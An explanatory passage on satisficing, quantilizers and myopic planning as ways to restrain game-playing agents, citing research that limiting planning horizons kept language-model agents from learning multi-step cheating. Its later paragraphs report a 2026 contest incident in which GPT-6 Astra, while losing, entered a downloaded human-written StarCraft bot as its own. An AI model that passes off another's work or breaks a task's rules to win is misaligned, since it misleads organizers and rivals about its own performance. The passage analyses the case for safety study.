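Many policies can meet the same target, including one that crushes the player in half the games and gives away the rest. As with satisficing, the target alone doesn't rule out extreme behaviour, so the designer needs another rule for choosing among the policies that meet it. That rule could be to prefer the moves people are most likely to play.

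### The cost of holding back

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization limits an agent's planning everywhere, even where planning is harmless, and so reduces performance too much for the safety it provides. The paper presents limiting how far ahead an agent plans as more promising. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that training with this limit, combined with feedback on whether each step seemed good, kept language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps.

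Lost performance matters much less for game opponents, since designers have to give up most of a strong engine's strength anyway.

An incident in October 2026 shows what an agent without such restraint can do in a game. In the StarSkirmish contest, each language model gets an hour to write a bot that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes a match on 2 October between three bots, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and a human programmer. GPT-6 Astra was struggling and, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-written bots, and entered it in place of its own bot.

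The organizer, Kai McPheeters, removed the borrowed code and let GPT-6 Astra continue. Reports differ on how the bot did afterwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) that the repaired bot could beat top competitors within hours. Two days later, Slashdot quoted McPheeters as saying the bot had failed to avoid a 0–1,000 record.

A stronger bot wins more games, which is enough to explain the swap without the headline about frustration. A satisficer that had to win half its games could have made the same swap. A quantilizer based on how people behave in such contests would have copied a rival at most 1/q times as often as people do.
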